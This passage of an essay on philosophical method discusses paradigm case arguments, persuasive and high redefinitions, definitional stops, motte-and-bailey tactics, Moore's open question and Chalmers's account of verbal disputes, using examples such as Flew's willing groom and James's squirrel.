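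Weatherson also thinks that facts about meaning can yield facts about the world. If "POTUS" refers to the President of the United States, and "POTUS" refers to Bush (he was writing in 2003), then Bush is the President. Similarly, if "knowledge" refers to justified true belief, and "knowledge" refers to knowledge, then knowledge is justified true belief. Both inferences are valid, but nobody could have found out that "POTUS" refers to Bush without finding out who held the office, so the first argument's conclusion adds nothing new. The argument about knowledge is similar on Weatherson's own theory, because what "knowledge" refers to depends partly on which properties are natural, which we can't learn by studying the word alone.

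### The paradigm case argument

Diogenes and Gettier used examples to refute definitions. In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers used examples to prove that things exist. They relied on paradigm cases, which are examples so central that people use them to teach the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* describes a sceptic who claims that nobody ever sees a person, because clothes hide most of the body and skin hides the rest. A defender of common sense answers that looking at a clothed person is what we teach children to call "seeing a person", so no argument could show that it isn't.

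The paradigm case argument resembles an earlier argument by G. E. Moore, who held up his hand, declared it certain that this was a human hand, and concluded that at least one material object existed. Donnellan's *Paradigm-Case Argument* (1967) points out that Moore asked whether the sceptic's premises were more certain than the existence of the hand, while the paradigm case argument depends on what words mean. The chicken counts against defining a human as a featherless biped in the way Moore's hand counts against the sceptic, because we are more certain that a chicken is not human than that the definition is correct.

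Norman Malcolm published the first explicit version in 1942. One of his targets was the claim that space and time do not exist. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone who denies that space and time exist must deny that anything is ever to the left of anything else, or happens after anything else.
2. To deny this and mean it, a person must understand "to the left of" and "after".
3. People can learn such expressions only from real instances.
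4. So if the sceptic understands the denial, it is false.

The third step goes further than Russell's claim that some words need ostension, because it requires the examples to be genuine. Donnellan doubts that they must be. A teacher could explain "red" with objects that only looked red, as long as the learner didn't find out. A sceptic could also reject the second step and say that talk about space and time contains a hidden contradiction, so nobody understands it. Malcolm replied that an expression people use to describe things can't be self-contradictory. But "time machine" is an ordinary expression, and Donnellan thinks someone might well show that it contains a contradiction.

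### Flew's willing groom

Antony Flew applied the argument to free will in the 1950s. His opponents held that earlier causes determine everything people do, so nobody acts freely. Flew described a man who, under no social pressure, marries the girl he wants to marry. He argued that people teach the phrase "of his own free will" by pointing to such cases, so nobody could discover that there are no free acts.

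At first Flew followed Malcolm and claimed that the phrase *must* be taught through real cases. That is wrong, because someone could explain the phrase with a definition, leaving open whether anything satisfies it, or with a story about an imaginary groom. Flew's own groom may well have been imaginary. His story would explain the phrase just as well in a world where every marriage was arranged and compulsory.

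Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, showed that a word can be meaningful without having real instances. A person can learn the word "miracle" from a definition, such as "an event which is in principle impossible to explain scientifically", or from imagined cases, such as a man who revives after being dead for a month. If a meaningful word required real instances, Flew, who was sceptical about miracles, would have to admit that they had happened, and that almost everything else named in the dictionary was real too. Watkins compared the paradigm-case argument to Anselm's proof of God, because both infer that a thing exists from the fact that we have a concept of it.

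By 1982 Flew had separated the factual part of his argument from the linguistic part:

1. Some men marry women they love and want to marry, without threats, pressure or compulsion.
2. Such cases are paradigm cases of free action.
3. So free actions exist.

People know the first premise from observation, and the defender supports the second by describing how people use the phrase. This version doesn't prove that there are miracles. Turning water into wine would be a paradigm case of a miracle, but the defender would still have to show that someone had done it.

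### Spies and smiling bridegrooms

Watkins had another objection, which also applies to the later version. A teacher can explain "red" by pointing at pillar boxes, but can't explain "spy" by pointing at spies, because a good spy looks like everyone else. A court therefore has to find out whether a defendant is a spy, and everyone ever convicted of spying could conceivably have been innocent. Watkins thought "free will" was like "spy", because a smiling bridegroom's freedom isn't visible in the way a pillar box's colour is.

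Watkins concluded that Flew faced a dilemma. If the grooms define "free", the word just means "like these grooms", and "the grooms acted freely" is a tautology, which can't refute a sceptic. Watkins made the same complaint about Susan Stebbing, who insisted against the physicist Arthur Eddington that desks are solid. If "solid" means "of the consistency of such things as desks", she had told Eddington nothing about desks. But if the grooms only illustrate "free", a sceptic can ask whether they are good illustrations, and the debate continues.

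Flew's defenders can use his two premises to answer the first half of the dilemma by saying that the meaning of "free" depends on a kind of case and not on particular men. It may then be trivial that anyone who marries as he wishes without compulsion acts freely, but it isn't trivial that there are such people. Watkins imagined a psychiatrist who thinks that Smith married under an obsessional compulsion, and he claimed that on Flew's view the psychiatrist contradicts himself. On the later version the psychiatrist doesn't, because he is only denying that Smith fits the description. But this answer depends on some people fitting the description, and a sceptic who thinks that every cause compels its effect can reply that no one who married ever has.

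The other half of the dilemma is harder to escape, because people may describe a real case while assuming something false about it. In a superstitious society, parents might explain "miracle" by referring to their leader's sudden recovery from a grave illness. The recovery was real, but they call it a miracle only because they think a spirit caused it. David Papineau and John Passmore suspect that free will is similar, and that people call the groom free because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that no earlier causes determined his choice.

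Defenders answer that this assumption doesn't fit the way people talk. We call the willing groom free and refuse to say the same of a groom who marries at gunpoint. Love explains the first groom's "I do" and fear explains the second's, and neither explanation seems more deterministic than the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2010 survey by Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle, in which ordinary people's ideas about free will were similar to Flew's. This is a good reply to the view that "free" simply means "uncaused", but the two grooms show only that coercion matters to how we use the word. People might also require that a free choice be undetermined, and assume that both grooms' choices were undetermined.

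Alasdair MacIntyre proposed a different test, in which the groom falls in love because of a hypnotist's suggestion. MacIntyre thought this groom would not have married of his own free will. Flew could reply that he had an ordinary groom in mind, but MacIntyre saw no relevant difference between explaining love by hypnosis and explaining it by glands. Yet if the two grooms are alike, one could just as well conclude that the hypnotised groom is free. The comparison shows that we should treat both grooms the same way, but not whether we should call them free.

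### What the sceptic denies

Arthur Danto accepted Flew's account of the ordinary phrase but thought it irrelevant to the philosophical problem of free will. In 1959 he wrote that when we say Smith married of his own free will, we mean roughly that no angry father was pointing a shotgun at him, not that nobody could have predicted the marriage.

Defenders reply that writers who use a familiar phrase in a special sense should warn their readers, and that most sceptics about free will don't. Some philosophers, including Frank Jackson, say explicitly that they are asking about free will as people ordinarily conceive it. The complaint is fair, but a sceptic can meet it by adding the warning. "Nobody acts freely, in the sense of acting without determining causes" is a less startling claim than "nobody acts freely", but Flew's example of the groom doesn't refute it.

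The sceptic may also accept the ordinary distinction and question how we act on it. J. O. Urmson pointed out that someone can learn which apples people call "good" and still ask whether we would do better to prefer others. Donnellan thinks doubts about free will may be of this kind. We don't praise or blame the coerced groom for his choice as we do the willing one. A sceptic can agree that the two men differ and ask whether the difference justifies treating them differently, if upbringing and heredity settled what each would do. Defenders can point out that everyday coercion does affect how much we blame people, but this only describes the practice that the sceptic wants them to justify.

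### Foxes and elephants

Malcolm summed up his view in the slogan "ordinary language is correct language". He explained it with a story about two men who see an animal in some bushes. Jones calls it a wolf and Smith calls it a fox, and when it comes out Jones sees that he was wrong. In a second story, both men see the animal clearly and agree about all its features. Jones admits that everyone calls such animals foxes, but insists that the correct word is "wolf". Malcolm thought this absurd, because nothing besides what people call such animals could make "wolf" the correct word.

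The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to chess. A rule that bishops move diagonally could make the game dull, but it can't be incorrect, because the rules determine which moves are correct. Likewise, our practice of calling certain things foxes can't be mistaken, and it makes "that is a fox" true of them. Diego Marconi objected in 2009 that people sometimes call a thing by a name only because it looks like something it isn't. Malcolm can accept this, since his slogan applies only when nobody is mistaken about the facts, but then nobody can use the slogan to find out whether they are mistaken about them.

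Donnellan illustrates the difficulty with a man who doubts that there are any elephants. The natural response is to take him to a zoo. If he sees no connection between the animals there and the word "elephant", he doesn't understand the word. But he might agree that they look like elephants and insist that they are camels with false noses and padding. Pointing at more of them won't help, because their appearance isn't in dispute. Someone would have to examine them. If they have no padding, they are elephants, and the man can't keep denying it without changing what he means by the word.

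Flew's groom marries without threats or pressure, and people say he does so "of his own free will." This usage shows that the phrase has a use and marks a real difference between him and a man forced to marry at gunpoint. If the phrase requires only the absence of threats and pressure, it applies to him and to many other people. But his friends could all describe him correctly without knowing whether events before his birth had already settled his choice.

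## How does redefining a word bring in a conclusion without argument?

Flew and the sceptic disagreed about what "free" ordinarily requires. Either of them could have taken a short cut by giving the word a meaning that suited him and then carrying on as if it were the ordinary one. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a city council has promised to build affordable flats, and later argues as follows:

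1. An affordable flat is one that someone on an ordinary wage can pay for. (Everyone believes this, which is why the promise was popular.)
2. For the council's purposes, "affordable" means "let for no more than 80 per cent of the market rent".
3. The council is letting its 400 new flats at 80 per cent of the market rent, so they are affordable.
4. So people on ordinary wages can pay for the new flats.

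If the market rent is £2,000 a month, the new flats cost £1,600, which may be far more than a nurse can pay. The council can stipulate any meaning it likes in step 2, and step 3 follows from that meaning. But step 4 goes back to the old meaning, and nobody has shown that the flats satisfy it.

The argument fails if the council uses an invented word. Suppose it calls a flat "zelt" if the rent is no more than 80 per cent of the market rent. All 400 flats are zelt, but nobody would infer that a nurse can live in one. The council would also have to show that people on ordinary wages can pay for zelt flats, and it has to show the same thing when it calls the flats "affordable".

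The council's definition fails the test of conservativeness. Nobody had beliefs about glims before the astronomer defined them, but people already believed that ordinary earners can pay for affordable flats. Adding the new definition to that belief lets the council prove that ordinary earners can pay 80 per cent of the market rent. That claim is about wages and rents and doesn't contain the word "affordable".

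### True culture and true temperance

A word can carry admiration or contempt as well as beliefs. Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, imagines a community where people call someone "cultured" if he is widely read and knows the arts. They come to admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment. Then someone who cares more about imagination announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accept this start to admire imaginative people as cultured, although nobody has argued that imagination deserves the admiration they used to give to learning.

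Stevenson called a definition persuasive if it changes what a word applies to but keeps the word's emotional force. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* describes a dialogue of his in which two people discuss a friend. One points out the friend's poor education and lack of literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other praises his imagination and originality, and concludes that he has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. They could agree on every fact about the friend and still disagree about whether he is cultured. If they replaced "cultured" with "well read" and "imaginative", they would have to discuss which quality matters more, and why.

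The words "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes an Aldous Huxley character who mocks the brewers' trade papers for praising "true temperance", meaning a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. A speaker can also keep applying a word to the same things but try to change the feeling attached to it, which Stevenson called a persuasive quasi-definition. In Casanova's account of his escape from a Venetian prison, an informer doesn't deny that he is a spy, but insists that a spy is really a friend of the state and a faithful servant of his prince.

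Stevenson's account was part of his emotive theory of ethics, which holds that moral words mainly express the speaker's attitudes and influence other people's. But Aberdein points out that one can recognise persuasive definitions without accepting that theory. One only has to accept that words can have favourable or unfavourable overtones that don't affect whether a sentence containing them is true.

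### No physicians in New York

In 1949 the philosopher Paul Edwards imagined someone who announces that there are no physicians in New York. The claim sounds astonishing until the speaker explains that by "physician" he means a person who has a medical degree and can cure any conceivable illness in less than two minutes. Edwards called this a high redefinition because it adds requirements to the ordinary ones. Someone could also use a low redefinition, which drops some of the ordinary requirements, to count everyone with a first-aid certificate as a physician and claim, just as misleadingly, that New York has plenty of physicians.

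Edwards was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had asked whether past sunrises give us any reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Edwards argued that people who doubt that they do have made a high redefinition of "reason", under which only conclusive proof counts. Past sunrises don't conclusively prove anything about tomorrow, but hardly anyone thought they did.

This is a good reply to someone who demands conclusive proof. But a sceptic may ask only why past sunrises make another one probable. Edwards can answer that people ordinarily call this kind of evidence a reason. That answer resembles the paradigm case argument and has the same limitation, since it describes our practice of relying on such evidence without showing that the practice is reliable.

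In Antony Flew's "no true Scotsman" example, a speaker redefines a word to escape a counterexample. In Flew's 1975 version, Hamish McDonald reads about a sex attacker in Brighton and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a man from Aberdeen who has done something worse. Instead of withdrawing his claim, McDonald says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

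McDonald began with a claim about how people from Scotland behave, which a newspaper report could refute. If "true Scotsman" now excludes anyone who commits such crimes, no report can refute the new sentence, but it no longer describes how people in Aberdeen behave. He wants the sentence to be as irrefutable as a definition and still count as praise for the Scots.

Plato's followers also changed their words after a counterexample, adding "with broad nails" to their definition of a human being. They did nothing wrong, because they had offered a definition and openly corrected it. Using the word "true" isn't always McDonald's mistake, either. "No true vegetarian eats beef" is harmless, since "vegetarian" already excludes people who eat beef.

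### Punishing the innocent

Critics of utilitarianism object that it could justify punishing an innocent man, for example by hanging him to prevent a riot. Some defenders have answered that this can't be unjust punishment, because punishment is by definition something done to an offender for an offence.

In 1959 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the name "definitional stop" to the answer that hanging an innocent man is, by definition, not punishment. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, explains that this answer fails because, even if the hanging isn't punishment, we still have to ask whether it would be right to do something so similar to him. Hart thought the stop kept people from examining the critics' question of why we should inflict such treatment only on people who have committed offences.

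In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls invented the word "telishment" for an institution whose officials may arrange the condemnation of an innocent person whenever they think it best for society. Nobody can dismiss telishment by saying that it isn't punishment. Rawls instead gave reasons for thinking that utilitarians would oppose it, such as the risk that officials would abuse their power and the fear that telishment would cause. A critic may doubt whether these reasons are strong enough, but they address the objection that utilitarianism would justify condemning innocent people.

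Hart's own definition was cautious. He took up earlier work by Flew and described only the "standard or central case" of punishment, which has five elements:

- It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It is for an offence against legal rules.
- It is of an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
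- An authority set up by the legal system imposes it.

The word "supposed" includes innocent people whom a court has convicted. Hart treated some other cases as secondary. Stanley Benn took a similar view in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, saying that it is "not a misuse" to talk of punishing the innocent, although such talk extends the primary meaning of "punishment".

Other writers restrict the word further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* quotes Susan Dimock's view that a penal system can "victimize" innocent people but can't "punish" them. A definition becomes a definitional stop when someone uses it to avoid a question. Dimock's usage doesn't do this in itself, because it gives the treatment of the innocent its own name, so anyone can still ask whether victimising them is ever justified. Thomsen reports a similar defence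 of narrow definitions, that separating the guilty from the innocent helps people discuss two distinct moral questions. MirzaeiGhazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, also denies that the danger of a definitional stop is a good reason to keep normative concepts out of the definition, and defines punishment as a response to *perceived* wrongdoing.

### Mottes and baileys

A speaker can also keep both meanings of a word and switch between them depending on who is listening. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, compares this to a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, a pleasant area of land protected only by a ditch. When seriously attacked, they retreated to the motte, a mound with a dark, damp stone tower, and they returned to the bailey once the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is an exciting claim that is hard to defend, and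 the motte is a dull but easily defended one.

Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power". In the same text, Foucault says we should understand "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this phrase throughout the passage. The striking claims then become ordinary remarks about institutions, for example that political and economic pressures affect the procedures by which a society produces statements.

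Foucault might instead have been offering a theory of what makes statements true. Shackel then applies a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires any theory of truth to imply sentences such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". In Ptolemy's time, society's procedures produced the statement that the sun goes round the earth. If that made the statement true, then by Tarski's condition the sun went round the earth. It didn't, so the theory is wrong. Foucault avoids this error only if he was giving the word "truth" a new meaning, and then he isn't talking about truth.

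Foucault's defenders can point out that he stated his definition openly, close to the claims that depend on it. In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel answers that if Foucault only meant procedures for producing statements, he had no reason to call them "truth" unless he wanted readers to draw conclusions about truth. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove bad faith. To show that Foucault or his followers moved between the two readings, a critic has to find places where they rely on the exciting one.

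The popular blog Slate Star Codex helped make the castle metaphor famous with *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), and many people now speak of a "motte-and-bailey fallacy". Shackel objects to this term in a blog post, because a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a motte and bailey is a body of claims. The fallacy occurs when someone offers arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. He adds that different people may make the two kinds of claim, with cautious scholars defending the motte while enthusiasts occupy the bailey.

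That extension makes the charge easy to misuse. Many respectable theories combine well-supported central claims with bolder ones, and a cautious scholar isn't responsible for everything an enthusiast says. Shackel's remark that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine is too strong, because the bolder claims may have their own evidence, which the critic still has to examine.

### Moore's open question

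G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no definition of "good" could establish what is good. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", then "Pleasure is good" means only that pleasure is pleasant, which gives nobody a reason to pursue it. Moore also noticed that a person can know something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two words had the same meaning, this would be like asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. Moore thought the same question remained open for every proposed definition. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define, and said people who identify it with a natural property such as pleasantness commit the "naturalistic fallacy".

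William Frankena replied in 1939 that Moore's charge of fallacy begs the question. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks the two words stand for one property. Before Moore can accuse that person of confusing two properties, he must show that there are two, which is what they disagree about. Frankena allowed that the definition might be wrong, but argued that its critics must show this before they can call it a fallacy.

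An open question of the kind Moore relies on is good evidence that two expressions differ in meaning, but much weaker evidence that they stand for different things. Someone can know that the liquid in a glass is water and still ask whether it is H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

Moore's argument therefore works against someone who thinks "pleasure is good" follows from the meaning of "good" and needs no other support. It doesn't refute someone who claims to have discovered what goodness is, the way chemists discovered what water is. But that person needs evidence, and what would count as evidence is much less clear for goodness than it was for water.

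Stevenson, in *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), allowed a definition to change a word's meaning somewhat. He compared the unclear question people start with and the clearer one that replaces it to a child and the man he becomes. But he required that people who understand the definition be able to say everything they want to say with the word in its new sense. Defining "good" as "pleasant" fails this requirement for anyone who still wants to ask whether pleasure is worth pursuing. Stevenson explained this by arguing that calling something good recommends it, whereas describing its properties doesn't. That would account for Moore's open question without assuming a property that nobody can define.

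### When blue dots become rare

People can also change how they apply a word without noticing. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging in colour from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. That share stayed the same for one group and fell in stages to 6 per cent for the other.

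As blue dots became rarer, people in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This also happened when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common or offered them money for consistent answers. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. The team found similar shifts when it asked people to pick out threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

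The experiments don't show exactly what changed. Participants may have widened their idea of blue, or a bluish-purple dot may have looked bluer to them after a long run of purple ones. In either case, they called a different set of dots blue at the end than at the beginning, though nobody had set out to redefine the word.

This can produce the same false conclusion as the council's argument. Suppose an ethics committee rejects ten proposals as unethical every year. Its members may conclude that researchers are behaving no better than before, when in fact the proposals have improved and the committee has become stricter. To check whether their standard has changed, they could mix old proposals with new ones and judge them all without seeing the dates.

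### When is a persuasive definition legitimate?

Ordinary arguments often use persuasive definitions, and doing so is not necessarily dishonest. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, describe Edward Schiappa's view that all definitions are persuasive because each one frames a situation in a particular way. In one of his examples, calling the American measures against Cuba a "quarantine" presented them as a justified precaution rather than an act of war.

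Macagno and Walton hold that persuasive definitions are sometimes reasonable. They think such definitions persuade because they contain implicit arguments that the listener may not notice. Calling the imaginative friend "cultured" puts him in a class and relies on the value people attach to that class to conclude that he deserves admiration. A listener who recognizes this argument can challenge either the classification or the value. Walton had argued earlier that one should judge such a definition by what the speaker uses it to do.

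Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed a stricter test in 1995. On his view, a redefinition may settle borderline cases if there is a theoretical reason to do so, but it may not exclude anything the word clearly applies to or include anything it clearly doesn't apply to. Aberdein objects that a new theory can itself make cases seem borderline, so people could create the uncertainty that their redefinition then exploits. But if the test counts only cases that were already borderline, it rules out too much. Aberdein gives the example of a remark attributed to Gandhi, that in a true victory the defeated do not hate the victor. The word "victory" already clearly applied to wins that left the defeated hating the victor, so the test would rule out this redefinition, even though it is unlikely to mislead anyone and suggests a reason for thinking about victory differently.

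Aberdein's own conditions concern how the speaker treats the listener:

- The speaker makes it clear that the definition depends on a particular theory.
- The speaker gives reasons for the change, and stronger ones if the rest of the argument depends on it. (An aphorism like Gandhi's needs much less defence than a premise does.)
- The speaker explains why the new meaning should belong to the familiar word and not to an invented one, for example by showing that it preserves the core of the old meaning.

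Aberdein discusses a dispute over the definition of rape. Liberals define rape as sex without one party's informed, rational consent. Some radical feminists use the word for any sex that the woman did not initiate out of her own desire, which by their own account includes much of the sex in ordinary marriages. Aberdein thinks they can use this definition legitimately if they explain and defend it, but not if, for example, they give an audience a figure for the number of rapes and let the audience assume the liberal definition.

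The city council could meet the same conditions. It could announce that "affordable" is a technical term in its housing reports and explain that it needs a rule its staff can apply to every flat. It would also have to explain why it chose that word, which would be difficult if hardly anyone on an ordinary wage could pay the rent. And before telling nurses they could live in the new flats, it would have to compare the rents with their wages.

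## How can one tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts?

The council and a tenants' group could argue for months about whether the new flats are affordable while agreeing about every rent and every nurse's salary, and they may not realise how little they disagree about. William James described a similar argument in *Pragmatism* (1907). On a camping trip, he came back from a walk to find the rest of the party arguing about an imaginary squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the other side runs round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves round the trunk just as fast, so the trunk is always between them. The man clearly goes round the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel.

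James told the campers that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east of it, then south, then west, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never beside it or behind it, because its belly always faces him, so in another sense he doesn't. Most of the party accepted this, although one or two called it a quibble and insisted that they meant "round" in plain English.

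### When is a dispute verbal?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers looks for a general account of disputes about words. He points out that nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a dispute about it is verbal. Two people who agree about what "going round" means might still argue over "The man goes round the squirrel" because one of them thinks the animal is a mouse.

One could replace the disputed word with each party's definition and see whether the disagreement disappears. This often works, but people can't always define the words they use. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael declares that the whale is a fish, while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood and that other fish have neither. He and the naturalist Linnaeus need not disagree about whales, and neither needs a definition of "fish".

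Another test compares propositions, the claims that people use sentences to make. On this test, a dispute is verbal if the two parties use the same sentence to express different propositions and agree about which of those propositions are true. Chalmers thinks this is too narrow, and offers what he calls the deferential squirrel case as a counterexample. Suppose both campers want "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers use it only in the compass sense. One camper then asserts the same proposition that the other denies, and the one who denies it is wrong. But they still agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, and would stop arguing once someone told them how other people use the phrase.

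Eli Hirsch, who has argued that many philosophical disputes about what objects exist are verbal, proposed a test that can handle this case. In Chalmers's paraphrase, we imagine each person living in a community where everyone talks as that person does. The dispute is verbal if the two, interpreting each other correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in his or her own language. One camper's community would use "go round" in the compass sense and the other's would use it in the front-and-back sense, so each camper could see that the other was right.

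Chalmers objects that Hirsch's criterion misses other mistakes about meaning. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true. Ben says that she lied because he thinks any false statement is a lie, though he would withdraw this after a little thought. He has the ordinary concept of lying but has described it badly. In a community of people just like him, "lie" would still have its ordinary meaning. Hirsch's criterion therefore doesn't count Ben's dispute with someone who denies that Sue lied as verbal, even though the two agree about what Sue said and what she believed.

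Chalmers's own account covers all these cases:

A dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal if it arises entirely from the parties' disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means.

The word "whole" matters because many disputes are only partly verbal. A word's meaning here also can't be just its extension, the set of things it applies to. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer disagree about whom "murderer" applies to, but they may mean the same thing by it.

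Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, raises two objections to Chalmers's account. The account works best if everyone who uses a word has beliefs about its meaning, at least unspoken ones. But small children use words competently before they can think about what words mean, and they can presumably have verbal disputes too. The second objection uses an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German replies that there are far fewer, because he assumes that "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, which is a million million. Many philosophers influenced by Putnam think that the content of a belief, like the meaning of a word, depends partly on the speaker's community. On that view, even the German believes that "seven billion" means seven billion, so he and the American don't disagree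 about what the word means, although their dispute is plainly verbal.

Chalmers anticipates the objection about unspoken beliefs and offers a rougher test, namely whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the meaning of the word. This doesn't help with the German, who on the view in question already agrees about the meaning. Cohnitz suggests instead comparing how the speakers would apply the word in every situation that might turn out to be real. The German would apply "a billion" to a much larger crowd than the American would, whatever either of them believes about meaning.

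Inga Vermeulen argued in 2018 that accounts based on the meaning of the disputed sentence miss some cases, because people also argue at cross purposes about what a speaker is trying to convey. For example, Ann knows that Tom ate every cake, but says that he ate some of them because she only wants to show that he broke his diet. Bob objects that Tom ate them all. Both know what "some" means, but Bob thinks Ann is implying that there are cakes left. A defender of Chalmers could count what a speaker implies as part of the meaning, though that is much broader than the usual sense of the word. Whichever account is right, the speakers can end these arguments by restating what they mean. The German can write his number in figures, and Ann and Bob can say how many cakes are left.

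### Banning the word

Chalmers turns this remedy into a procedure that he calls the method of elimination:

1. The parties stop using the disputed word and its close synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If they find one, and their disagreement about it isn't verbal too, the original dispute wasn't wholly verbal. If there is no such sentence, it was wholly verbal, apart from some exceptions that involve very basic concepts.

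If two people stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether Simpson cut his ex-wife's throat, their dispute was about more than a word. People who stop using "planet" will probably find that they agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit. They may still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count that as part of a dispute about Pluto, because it bears on the dispute only through what "planet" should mean. If the parties find a new sentence they disagree about but can't tell whether that disagreement is verbal, they ban its main word too and repeat the test.

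Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Hibbard about smiley faces, had recommended much the same thing a few years earlier. In his *Disputing Definitions* (2008), two characters, Albert and Barry, argue about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert thinks it does because the fall makes the air vibrate, while Barry thinks it doesn't because nobody has the experience of hearing it. They never disagree about what happens in the forest. When they look the word up in *Merriam-Webster*, they find support for both views, since it lists pressure waves and the sensation of hearing as separate senses of "sound".

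Yudkowsky then imagines going back fifteen minutes, before the argument starts, to ask them how they would define "sound". Neither cares, and Barry suggests tossing a coin. Asking this is a useful test, because if two people would have accepted either definition before arguing, probably nothing they care about depends on which one they use.

Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) takes its name from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. If Albert and Barry can't say "sound", Albert has to say that the tree causes vibrations and Barry that it causes no experience of hearing, and they no longer contradict each other. The ban can also expose a disagreement hidden by a shared word. Suppose Albert counts someone as human only if hemlock would kill them, and Barry only if they would survive it. Both may say that Socrates is human but expect opposite results when he drinks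 hemlock. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, but that they might turn out to expect very different things if they had to describe it without using the term.

### Free will without the word "free"

For disputes about what something is, Chalmers recommends a version of elimination called the subscript gambit, which gives each party's definition its own label. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using "freedom" by itself and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. Flew's willing groom has freedom₁, because he marries the woman he wants to marry. If causes before his birth settled his choice, he lacks freedom₂. Both philosophers can accept these two claims,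 whatever they think about free will.

They can now look for a sentence about freedom₁ or freedom₂ that they still disagree about. They could try "Nobody is morally responsible for an act without freedom₂". If they disagree about that, they had a real dispute, although they may need to ban "morally responsible" too to be sure. But they might agree that the groom's freedom₁ makes him responsible enough to deserve some praise or blame, and that only freedom₂ could make anyone deserve punishment for its own sake. If they also agree about everything else that seemed to depend on free will, they were arguing only about how much responsibility a kind of freedom must support to be called "free will".

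Chalmers thinks a dispute about free will may be verbal between one pair of philosophers and substantive between another, so it is a mistake to ask whether the problem of free will as a whole is verbal. He suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen disagreed about moral responsibility itself, whereas J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have agreed about it and used "free will" differently.

Yudkowsky would ban more words. He tells people arguing about free will to avoid "choose", "decide" and "responsible" as well, and to describe what they could observe and the mechanisms behind it. He also warns against replacing a banned word with a new one, although in *Disputing Definitions* he lets Albert and Barry call their two kinds of sound an "alberzle" and a "bargulum". New labels are harmless when they stand for something the parties have already described, as freedom₁ and freedom₂ do. But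 someone who replaces "free will" with "true agency" still has to explain what the new term means.

People who know that the groom has freedom₁ and lacks freedom₂ often still want to know which of the two is *really* freedom, much like the campers who wanted the plain English sense of "round". Chalmers replies that they may be asking how English speakers use the word, or which ability our ordinary concept picks out. Linguists and psychologists can investigate both questions, but nothing else about the groom depends on the answers. He gives the example of a prize that someone will pay only if the man goes round the squirrel. A judge who already knew how both of them moved could decide whether to award it by finding out how people use the phrase. But if an asteroid's path depended on a particle's location, nobody could find out where the particle was by studying the word "location".

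A critic may answer that whether freedom is freedom₁ is a question about freedom, not language, and so is worth getting right for its own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be strange to value the answer once we know what each ability is and how valuable it is. Putnam holds that chemists discovered what water is. Chalmers's view allows that they made a discovery, because people who had banned the word "water" could still have been wrong about what the liquid in the lakes was made of. It suggests only that visitors to Twin Earth who knew all about XYZ would have little left to discover by asking whether it was really water.

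### When there are no other words left

Eliminating the disputed words gives a strange result in some moral disputes. Suppose a consequentialist thinks that breaking a certain promise would be right because it would have the best results, and a Kantian thinks it would be wrong. If they ban "right" and "wrong", they can still disagree about whether one ought to break it. If they ban "ought", they will need another moral word. Without any moral words, they can't state their disagreement, and they may agree about everything else, including who would gain and who would feel betrayed.

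Chalmers thinks they have run out of vocabulary, not that they were arguing about words. The same would happen to people whose only adjective was "tall" if they banned it while arguing about someone's height. He calls a concept bedrock if people can have a real disagreement involving it that they can't restate in more basic terms. Consciousness is another of his candidates. Asking whether a mouse has experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, just repeats the question of whether it is conscious. Hardly any words are like this. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and use, and still disagree about whether it is a car, nobody will believe that "car" is bedrock.

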